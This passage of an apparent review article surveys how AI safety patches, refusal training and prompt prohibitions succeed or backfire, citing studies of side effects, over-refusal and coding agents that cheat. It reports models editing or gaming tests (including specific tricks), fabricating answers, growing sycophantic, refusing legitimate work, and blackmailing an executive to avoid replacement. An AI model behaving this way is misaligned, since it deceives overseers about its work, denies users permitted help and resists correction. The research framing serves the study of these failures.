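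These failures were mostly odd or unhelpful, and none involved the broad harmful behaviour of emergent misalignment. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. But the Tülu 3 experiment shows that ordinary training data can create the kind of link that Dubiński and colleagues produced deliberately, and that balancing the data can weaken it.

### How much the hidden behaviour matters

All three remedies can still be worth using. They remove most misalignment under ordinary prompts, which make up most of a model's use, and often reduce it under cued prompts too. The remaining risk depends on how common the cue is. If GPT-4o misbehaved 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts and 22.3% of the time on cued ones, and one prompt in ten contained the cue, the overall rate would be about 2.6%. The rate would be far higher for a coding product in which most prompts resembled the cue.

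The experiments are a poor guide to how often leading models give misaligned answers. They mostly used short fine-tuning runs with thousands of examples of a single fault, and Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy. They did not test full reinforcement learning. The answers counted as misaligned also ranged from offensive opinions to dangerous advice, so the percentages don't measure how often a patched model would help someone build a weapon.

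Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists inoculation as a backup measure in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company accepts that training may leave misaligned behaviour in some contexts, but considers this a less severe risk because it sees no reason to expect the behaviour to be strategic or consistent across contexts. The main danger it identifies is a context that happens both to trigger a harmful action and to offer a good opportunity for one, which it expects to be rare.

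That argument concerns a model that causes harm on its own. It is less reassuring about dangerous help, because a user who wants such help can try many prompts until one works. A developer who knows which training examples were bad can look for those prompts before users do, by including the subjects and formats of the bad examples in safety tests. Without that knowledge, the developer has to rely on broad automated searches, which may find no problem only because they missed the cue.

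## How suppressing one behaviour can strengthen another

A patch can reduce the behaviour it targets but make the model worse in another way. Sometimes a different fault appears in the cases where the old one used to. At other times, the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, so training that changes one also changes the other.

### When one cheat replaces another

Suppose that a coding model solves a task honestly 50% of the time, uses cheat A 30% of the time and uses cheat B 20% of the time. The developer adds a check that catches every use of A, and training reduces A's probability to zero. The probabilities still have to add up to 100%. If the other two options grow in proportion, then

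honest solutions = 50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

cheat B = 20 / (50 + 20) ≈ 29%.

Total cheating falls from 50% to 29%, so the patch is worth having. But B becomes nearly 1.5 times as common as before, and a developer who tracks only A would report complete success.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift from the original model would produce this proportional growth if training ran to its ideal end point. Each option's final probability would be its original probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. An undetected use of B earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the ratio between them stays at 5 to 2 however heavily the developer penalises A.

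Real training may divide A's 30 percentage points differently.

| Where A's share goes | Honest | Cheat B | Total cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to honest solutions | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| In proportion | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| All to cheat B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row is plausible if the model used A mainly on tasks it could not solve honestly. Once the check blocks A, B is the only way left to score on those tasks, so the patch doesn't reduce cheating.

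### When two behaviours share weights

Two behaviours can also affect each other when they never compete for the same reply. Let L_A be the loss on examples that correct behaviour A, and L_B the loss on examples that correct behaviour B. The gradient g_A lists how quickly L_A rises as each weight increases, and g_B does the same for L_B. A training step against A subtracts ηg_A from the weights, where η is the step size. For a small step, the effect on B is about

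change in L_B ≈ −η(g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds up the results. Take a model with only two weights, with g_A = (1, 0.5), g_B = (−0.6, 0.4) and η = 0.1:

change in L_A ≈ −0.1 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = −0.125

change in L_B ≈ −0.1 × (1 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.4) = +0.04.

The step improves the model on A and makes it worse on B. Most of the conflict comes from one weight, which has to fall to correct A and rise to correct B.

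A developer who knows about B can train on both sets of examples at once, subtracting η(g_A + g_B). L_A then falls by 0.085 and L_B by 0.012. Progress on A is about a third slower, but B no longer gets worse. This method protects only the behaviours the developer thought to include. Developers do something similar when they mix harmless requests into refusal training.

A real model has billions of weights, and training takes many steps, so the formula is only a local approximation. The dot product may be close to zero for unrelated behaviours. But shared weights can spread even a trivial habit, such as the goblin metaphors that OpenAI rewarded in one personality and then found in others.

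### Patches for harmful content, privacy and bias

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, looked for such side effects in 14 models that already had a patch against harmful content, biased answers or leaks of private data. They compared each model with its unpatched original. The table gives some of the relative changes, and a dash marks the area the patch was meant to improve.

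| Aim of the patch | Patched model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Leaks private email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less bias | Llama-2-7B, edited weights | +72% | +20% | +21% |
| Less bias | Mistral-7B, DPO | +9% | +10% | +71% |
| Less harmful content | Mistral-7B, unlearning | – | – | +52% |
| Less harmful content | Zephyr, unlearning | – | – | +27% |
| More privacy | Llama-2-7B chat, unlearning | +2% | +100% | – |
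| More privacy | Llama-2-7B, noise added in training | +45% | +7% | – |

All four bias patches in the study made models comply with more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. The models had become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than simply more cautious or more permissive.

After the patch, Zephyr answered 37% fewer direct requests for private information. But when testers gave it the start of a sentence that called for a real person's email address, it supplied the correct address 27% more often than before. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed this increase and concluded that privacy had improved.

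The changes are relative, so their practical importance is hard to judge. A 71% rise could be from 7% to 12% or from 0.7% to 1.2%. The researchers also ran each test five times on the same questions, often at a temperature of zero, which makes the runs almost identical. As a result, even a 0.49% change counted as statistically significant, but that is little evidence of what would happen with different questions. Most of the models were small and are now old.

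To explain the side effects, Meng and colleagues searched for individual neurons that raise one risk and lower another. In one Mistral model, they found about 458 neurons that strongly influenced bias. They also found 26 with opposite effects on bias and privacy, and 19 with opposite effects on bias and harmful content. After most patches, the activity of such neurons had shifted in the direction expected from the change in risk. This fits the idea of shared weights. The researchers suggest training that leaves those neurons alone, but did not test whether it would prevent the side effects.

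Bias patches damaged privacy much more than privacy patches worsened bias, even when the researchers applied both to the same two small models. The gradient formula does not predict this difference, because the dot product is the same in either direction. In the example, an equal step against B would raise A's loss by the same 0.04. The difference probably comes from factors the formula leaves out, such as how far each method moves the weights and how changes in the model affect each test's score.

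### Why consistency training increased sycophancy

A single procedure can also weaken some faults and strengthen others. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself, for instance across several attempts at the same question. These methods are cheap because the model supplies its own training answers, and developers use related steps when they build chat models.

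The researchers made 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each organism had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, with tricks such as writing the expected test results into a program.
- Emergent misalignment, which came from training on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, which came from about 20 arithmetic examples. In each one the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.
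- A misleading shortcut, in which the model judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five created training answers from the faulty model's own output, for example by choosing the most confident of three attempts or having the model revise a draft. The other two trained the model to process a leading question as it would a neutral version of the same question.

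| Fault | Comparisons in which it became less common | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | 63% |
| Misleading shortcut | 86 of 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | 25% |

Sycophancy increased in most comparisons, whereas it would have decreased in about half of them if the training had no systematic effect. The average changes were modest for the five methods that created new answers, with reward hacking falling by 9.1 percentage points and sycophancy rising by 4.2. The two methods based on neutral questions cut reward hacking by about 50 points, but the resulting models scored only 26% to 28% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Much of the 50-point reduction may therefore reflect damage to the models.

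One possible cause is how a method selects answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than honest ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers then gives a sycophantic one unless all three are honest, so the rate rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 50%. Africa and Mani proved a general version of this, but found that the scores in their experiments were mostly weakly related to the faults. Training on a single answer, without selection, reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among several.

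The researchers think that the overall change in the training answers matters more, and that its effect depends on how much the fault varies from answer to answer. The reward hacks took many forms. Some models repeated the same question to inflate a count, and others guessed at the tests. Sycophantic answers nearly always followed one template of validation and praise. When a smaller and a larger model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training a model to agree with itself should therefore reduce an erratic fault more easily than a consistent one.

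Selection and revision may still have contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Training on the model's most likely answer left sycophancy almost unchanged, while having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8 points. However, only one of the direct comparisons with the simpler method was statistically significant.

The two methods based on neutral questions had a more obvious problem. These models were often sycophantic even when the question was neutral, so the training reproduced the sycophancy. Earlier researchers used the same methods to reduce sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models whose answers to neutral questions were usually sound.

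Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged in the chat version, so the result is less worrying for finished chat products. At 70 billion weights, however, none of ten runs reduced reward hacking, and the average rate rose by 23 points, though the researchers ran each setup only once.

Consistency training also made dangerous help more likely. On a test that scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Faulty models that write useless answers also score near zero, so part of the rise may have come from the models writing more coherently after the training.

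### Why training for warmth can increase errors

Sycophancy can also grow when developers train for a quality that users like. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models make more mistakes and are more sycophantic. The instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style were to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same.

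The model therefore probably did not copy the added errors from the rewritten answers. More likely, validating someone's feelings and agreeing with their beliefs depend on some of the same weights. The two often go together in ordinary conversation, and warm but accurate answers do not teach the model to separate them. Examples in which the assistant comforts a user and also corrects a mistake might teach it to do so.

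*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) recounts a related problem at OpenAI in 2025, when a change to GPT-4o's training made the model excessively agreeable. The company soon withdrew the change.

### Excessive refusal

The most familiar side effect of refusal training is that the model also refuses legitimate requests. Even a small increase in these refusals can matter, because legitimate requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. The system prompt that Anthropic tested on Claude Fable 5.1 cut the failure rate on harmful requests by 4.86 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 0.34 points. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 wrongful refusals. That trade-off may be easier to justify when the harmful answers concern weapons than when they concern mild profanity.

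A model's overall refusal rate does not show whether it strikes this balance well. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biological research prompts and used a measure called Youden's J. For refusals it can be written as

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused.

J is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of both scores zero, while one that refuses 70% of dangerous requests and 10% of legitimate ones scores 0.6. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test, but its J was near zero and lower than those of Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its refusals hardly distinguished dangerous work from legitimate work. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

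Agents show a similar imbalance. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), leading models had to decide whether to go ahead with workplace actions. They wrongly refused authorised actions 471 times and wrongly allowed unsafe ones only 15 times, though these counts depend partly on the mix of cases in the test. The sharpest failures came when a real risk had existed but the evidence had already ruled it out. Models seemed to respond to familiar signs of danger and give too little weight to evidence that the danger had passed.

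Rewording a harmless request without changing its meaning may also affect whether a model refuses it. Most tests of excessive refusal give each request only once, but *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) rewords harmless requests in this way and measures how often a model switches from answering to refusing.

*BioTIER* (2026) cites a test of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. But it also cites a training method, based on structured reasoning about the request, that reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe. The trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals therefore depends partly on the training data.

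*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests about political persuasion. When the training data paired harmful requests with similar but legitimate ones, the model wrongly refused 3% to 8% of legitimate requests near the boundary between the two. Without those pairs, the rate reached 49%. Adding harmless requests that looked dangerous also cut wrongful refusals sharply, but made the model comply with more harmful requests.

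Developers have also begun to train models to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. A model asked how a disease spreads might, for example, explain transmission and prevention but leave out laboratory methods. The approach suits subjects such as biology, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker.

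Partial answers also make refusal counts less useful as a measure of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, so some answers were safe even though they weren't refusals. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, some responses opened with a refusal but then gave the dangerous content, so counting them as refusals would miss the harm. A test of partial answers therefore has to grade the information they contain.

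### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, makes the stronger claim that safety instructions can cause the harm they are meant to prevent, an effect Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Fukui ran 1,584 simulations, each with ten copies of a model playing people in a residential facility. Over 15 turns, the script escalated from minor friction to sexual coercion and enforced silence. Some or all of the characters had a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

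The main measure, the Collective Pathology Index, comes from counts of words and symbols:

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective language,

with each part converted to a standard scale. In simulations with Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to all ten characters lowered the average index in English from 1.27 to −1.22. In Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Across 16 languages, the index fell in eight and rose in the other eight.

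The design does not support the claim that the instruction caused harm in half of the languages. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether each language's index had risen or fallen, which guarantees a difference between the groups in that first round of data. Over the whole experiment, the increase in the "rising" group was not statistically significant. The groups differed in the number of private thoughts, which the software recognised from brackets and asterisks, but not significantly in sexual content or protective language. An increase in bracketed thoughts is weak evidence that a group has become more harmful.

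The paper also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between words and actions, in 15 of the 16 languages, but this result has a more basic problem. The formula for dissociation adds private thoughts and protective language and subtracts sexual content. If the instruction worked as intended and made characters speak more protectively and avoid sexual content, the score would therefore rise.

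The instruction was also in English in every language condition, so the Japanese result might reflect the mixture of languages. Fukui acknowledges this and did not test a Japanese version of the instruction on its own. The Japanese increase did not appear in GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model, while in English the index fell in all three models, though not significantly in Qwen. According to the abstract, all four experiments were preregistered, with plans made public in advance, but according to the methods section, the one in which the Japanese effect was found was not.

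When Fukui told Japanese-speaking characters to address people by name, they used names far more often, but about 86% of their protective remarks were still general appeals to group harmony, compared with about 89% before. The instruction changed the wording much more than the content. A developer who relies on an English safety instruction should test its effect in every language the product supports and judge what the model does as well as what it says.

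### When one patch reduces several faults

Suppressing one behaviour can also weaken another. In the gradient example, if g_B were (0.6, 0.4) instead of (−0.6, 0.4), the dot product would be 0.8, and the same step against A would lower B's loss by 0.08. This should happen when two faults have a common cause. Emergent misalignment is an obvious candidate, because He and colleagues were able to use general safety examples to reduce its many kinds of harmful answer at once.

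Meng and colleagues also found that patching one problem can reduce others. After one patch against harmful content, a model answered 83% fewer direct privacy requests and made 31% fewer errors in recognising stereotypes. A privacy patch that taught another model to reply "I don't know" cut its stereotype recognition errors by 47%, but the model also complied with 8% more harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, training to refuse political persuasion also increased refusals on other harmful subjects, but it led to more excessive refusal unless the training included legitimate requests.

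A developer can estimate some of these effects before training by calculating the gradients for two behaviours on a sample of examples and checking the sign of their dot product. This takes little compute compared with a full training run, but it requires examples of both behaviours, so the developer cannot use it to find a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

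## What explicit prohibitions in the prompt do and fail to do

Patching a model by further training requires examples, a training run and a new round of tests. A developer can add a written prohibition to the system prompt in minutes. It applies to every conversation started after that, and the developer can delete it just as quickly if it causes trouble. However, the tendency behind the fault stays in the model's weights.

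### How an instruction acts

A prohibition in the prompt changes the activity inside the network, which changes the scores of the possible next tokens. Training also affects these scores, through the weights. If training has made an unwanted reply very likely, the prohibition has to lower that reply's score a lot before the model writes something else.

A simplified formula shows how much this matters. If an unwanted reply has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). An instruction that lowers the reply's score by *s*, relative to the alternatives, gives

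odds with the instruction = *e*^(−*s*) × odds without it.

With *s* = 4, the instruction multiplies the odds by about 0.018.

| Probability without the instruction | Probability with it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 64% |

The same prohibition nearly eliminates a weak tendency to give the unwanted reply but usually fails against a very strong one. In practice, the prohibition's effect *s* also varies from prompt to prompt, and it can be negative, meaning that the prohibition makes the unwanted reply more likely.

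### Forbidding a single word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this for single words in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model answered every prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. (The figures here come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran all the experiments.)

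Rana's measure of "semantic pressure", *P*₀, is the probability that the model's answer begins with the word when nothing forbids it. It adds up the different ways of writing the word, *v*, such as with or without a capital letter:

*P*₀ = Σ P(*v* | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, *v*).

The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris".

The model answered each prompt 16 times under the ban. The curve that best fitted the 40,000 answers was

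P(forbidden word appears) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀)),

which gives about 5% when the pressure is zero, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The measured rates were 5% for pressures below 0.2 and 44% for pressures of at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so it predicts the average for a group of prompts much better than the result for any one of them.

Rana then measured how far the ban lowered the word's probability. Among the high-pressure prompts, the average drop was 0.90 when the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban and 0.19 when it did not. A word that started at 0.95 would fall to 0.05 in the first case and to 0.76 in the second. Part of this gap comes from how Rana sorted the prompts, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remains likely.

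The ban sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. In 62 of the 1,004 prompts with a pressure below 0.2, the word was the most probable answer under the ban, and in those 62 the ban had raised its probability by an average of 0.41. Across all pressures, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, so the popular idea that telling a model not to say something makes it say it describes only a minority of them. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not enough, and in the rest it made little difference. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of successes.

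### What happens in the network's layers

The model has 28 successive layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana converted the activity at each layer into a probability for the forbidden word. This probability stayed close to zero through layer 21 in every case. Successes and failures diverged from layer 22 onwards. The probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the ban worked, but kept rising through the last layer when the ban failed.

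In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, such as from the instruction to the place where the answer begins, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For high-pressure prompts, the last layer's feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by only 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical figures.

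To test whether the late layers caused the difference, Rana replaced the activity at one layer in 250 prompts with the activity from the same prompt without the ban. Replacing activity up to layer 17 changed almost nothing. In the last two layers, it raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes, undoing part of the suppression. In failures, replacing activity in the later layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been raising it.

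The model's attention to the words "Do not" and to the forbidden word was about the same when the ban failed as when it worked, so the failures do not seem to come from overlooking the instruction.

### Two other tests of forbidden words

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) started from the psychological finding that people who try not to think of something may think of it more. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that introduced a topic, forbade one word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most models, the forbidden word was more probable shortly after the ban than after the longest stretches of text. This rebound was strongest when the added text was related to the topic and weakest when it was simple repetition.

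This evidence that bans backfire is weaker than it sounds. Both conditions in the main comparison followed a ban, so the difference between them may reflect only how recently the prompt had mentioned the word. The researchers also measured probabilities rather than what the models wrote, and no user would notice a probability doubling from 0.001% to 0.002%. Some of the models, such as GPT-2, were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer and larger models, showed little or no rebound.

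Mann and colleagues traced most of the rebound to 15–20 attention heads, concentrated in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive difference near the end of the network. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is still unclear where inside a network a ban succeeds or fails.

The most encouraging results come from Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards and counted a description as valid only if it avoided both the forbidden words and words with the same root. Gemma-3-4B's descriptions were valid 34.0% of the time without the list, and 91.2% of the time with the list and an instruction to avoid the words on it. GPT-OSS-20B reached 72.2% when it answered immediately and 97.4% when it reasoned first. People who gave spontaneous,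 spoken-style descriptions scored 82.1% by the same standard.

The task probably explains most of the difference between Rana's failures and these successes, because a ban is much easier to follow when the model has something else to write. Rana's prompts asked for one word and forbade the only natural answer, but a Taboo player can describe a hammer in many ways without mentioning nails.

### How far this applies to dangerous help

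A ban on dangerous help covers a subject rather than a word, so a model could avoid every word on a list and still explain how to make a weapon. None of the three studies tested requests for dangerous help, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often a safety instruction will fail.

The starting tendency probably does matter here too. A refusal-trained model already declines most plainly harmful requests, so a safety instruction has only a weak tendency to suppress. Anthropic's consumer system prompt had this advantage when it cut one model's odds of failure by a factor of about 12. If an attacker disguised a request so well that the model would answer it 90% of the time without the prompt, the same reduction in odds would still leave a failure rate of 43%. Real prompts don't have such a uniform effect, but the calculation illustrates why an instruction can work very well in ordinary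 use and poorly against a determined attacker.

Naming the forbidden thing may also carry a small risk. Rana suggests forbidding a category (cities) rather than one member of it (Paris), but did not test whether this works better. The risk can be larger for models with a behaviour that normally appears only after a cue, because an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the behaviour.

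### The ban on goblins

The goblin case is a harmless example of a prohibition in a released product, and OpenAI documented it unusually well. The first clear sign came in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that most goblin mentions came from the Nerdy personality. That personality produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT, based on the shares given earlier. The company then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with goblins or gremlins.

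The company also describes a feedback loop that may have helped the habit spread beyond that personality. RL rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained goblins. The model then wrote about goblins more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

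In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also fixed the rewards and training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. The remaining remedy was a ban on mentioning goblins in the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the ban on mentioning creatures, which names six and then covers all others. The general category matters because a ban on goblins alone might have led the model to mention elves more often. The ban exempts relevant mentions, so the model can still answer a question about pigeons.

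OpenAI gave no figures for goblin mentions with and without the ban, so we don't know how much the ban reduced them. An instruction in Codex's prompt also does nothing in a product with a different prompt. Gizmodo reported on the chat logs of a Google employee who used GPT-5.5 in agents built with other software. At least one agent used the word "goblin" several times in a single day. This is only one person's experience, but it is what we would expect if the habit remained in the weights.

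A quick ban in the finished model's prompt and repaired training for later models were a sensible way to stop a coding assistant from talking about goblins. Dangerous help is harder to prevent because some users want it and will try to get around the instruction, whereas hardly anyone was trying to make the assistant talk about goblins.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The best measurements of how well prohibitions work against more serious behaviour come from studies of coding agents. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. A program that followed the description could not pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

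One study tested four prompts on 103 short programming problems. All four prompts banned modifying the tests, in capital letters. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if a test contradicted the problem description, explain the conflict, and not tailor the code to pass that test. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the problems with looser wording and on 1% with the strictest. The prompt made no significant difference to how well models solved unaltered versions of the problems.

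Some of the 92% may reflect confusion, because a model told both to follow the description and to pass every test has to break one of the two instructions. However, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt left out the demand to pass every test, so that demand cannot explain most of the cheating.

Strict wording helped much less on 349 tasks from real software projects, which involve many files and give the agent more tools. On these tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Claude models mostly broke the ban on modifying the tests by editing them anyway. As with the two cheats in the previous section, the ban also left other methods available, and GPT-5 and o3 often used these. For example, they created an object that counted as equal to any text, or a program that returned different outputs for the same input depending on how many times the test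 had called it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a broader test, with eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers did not intend. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent could avoid bad ratings by not giving angry customers the link to the rating page.

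They then added an instruction that explicitly forbade the exact trick. Gaming became less common in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming problems with a faulty test. The researchers point out that real developers could not write such exact bans, because they would not know every trick in advance.

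Bans may have a weak effect in programming because reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more likely to game their instructions, especially in coding. The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after this training, and the later model in each pair gamed its instructions more often. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The models in this comparison were not the ones that received the bans, so the results only suggest this explanation.

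METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated heavily on a task to speed up a training program. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week project that reproduced the result. The model cheated in all ten runs, and explicitly telling it to train a model and not copy the reference one did not help. When a single added line threatened disqualification for cheating, the model cheated in three runs out of ten. The sample was small, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

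Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results with and without a prompt against cheating. The table lists them alongside the other results.

| Task | Model | Cheating with no ban or looser wording | Cheating with a ban or stricter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
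| Short problems, *ImpossibleBench* | o3 | above 85% | 33% |
| Software projects, *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Software projects, *ImpossibleBench* | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Speeding up training, BlueDot | o3 | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| Impossible coding, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
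| Impossible computer tasks, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible computer tasks, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prohibition or stricter wording reduced cheating in every row but the last, where cheating rose. That increase could be chance if the test was small, or the wording could have backfired in the way Rana found. The reductions in the other rows range from 5 to 91 percentage points, so a developer cannot assume that a ban that worked on one task or model will work on another.

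These agents cheated on tests, which is less serious than harming someone. Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) tested behavior closer to real harm. Models handled email for a fictional company, and many blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not end it. Later training, covered in the next section, removed it in tests.

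Developers have begun to test separately whether models obey such limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions, which covers whether the model respects warnings.

### What makes a prohibition work better

Precise wording often helps. Naming the exact trick nearly ended invalid sales, and the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt described the cheating to avoid in more detail than the others did. But that prompt also gave the model an honest alternative to cheating, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the description. In the BlueDot project, more precise instructions made no difference. A ban on one method also does not cover other methods. The goblin ban dealt with this by combining specific examples with a general category.

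The evidence for offering a permitted alternative is stronger because researchers have tested it separately. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop work on the software projects and ask for a human when they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in their performance on ordinary tasks. This option reduced GPT-5's cheating far more than stricter wording had on the same tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

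Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the model and the task. They gave agents a set of written tasks, one of which was in an empty file. Some agents made up an answer, as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised an article that did not exist. When the prompt told agents to skip any task they could not do, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the programming problems. Across the settings where the researchers tried it, the option greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly.

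An alternative probably helps because an agent facing an impossible task otherwise has no honest way to finish. Repeated failure may add to the problem. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several attempts with feedback, average cheating on the software projects rose from 33% to 38%. A model asked for dangerous help, by contrast, can always refuse. The closest equivalent would be a prompt that specifies which safe part of the answer the model may give, but none of these experiments tested that.

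More time to reason can help a model follow a rule, but it can also help the model find a loophole. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-OSS-20B's compliance in Taboo, where the model could check its description against the list of forbidden words. But in the specification gaming tests, models given more reasoning gamed their instructions slightly more often.

A developer can sometimes also remove the means of breaking a rule. Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, which stopped agents from editing them. This worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, though agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests altogether cut cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at honest work. Candussio and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they blocked forbidden words directly. Gemma's share of valid descriptions rose to 98.5%, but one card's list included a common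 Italian phrase, so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions.

A prohibition can have different effects if developers use it during training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found strict prompts against cheating made models more likely to sabotage and lie. A model that earns a high score by cheating despite such a prompt may learn to disregard instructions more generally.

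None of these experiments compared the same prohibition with and without a reason. One *ImpossibleBench* prompt told the model that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed tests, which comes close to a reason, but it also asked the model to look for flaws and report them. The prompt that threatened o3 with disqualification did not explain why cheating was wrong. Explaining a rule could plausibly help a model apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention, as many prompt writers believe, but these tests provide no evidence that it does. The better evidence on reasons comes from experiments that put them into the training data.

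## Whether training on reasons generalises better than training on examples

Most refusal training gives a model examples of the right behaviour and relies on it to generalise from them. A developer can also include the reasons for the behaviour, hoping the model will apply them in situations the examples missed. Anthropic tried this after its 2025 tests, in which Claude Opus 4 and other models blackmailed a fictional executive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data, with and without reasons.

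### Why the safety training missed blackmail

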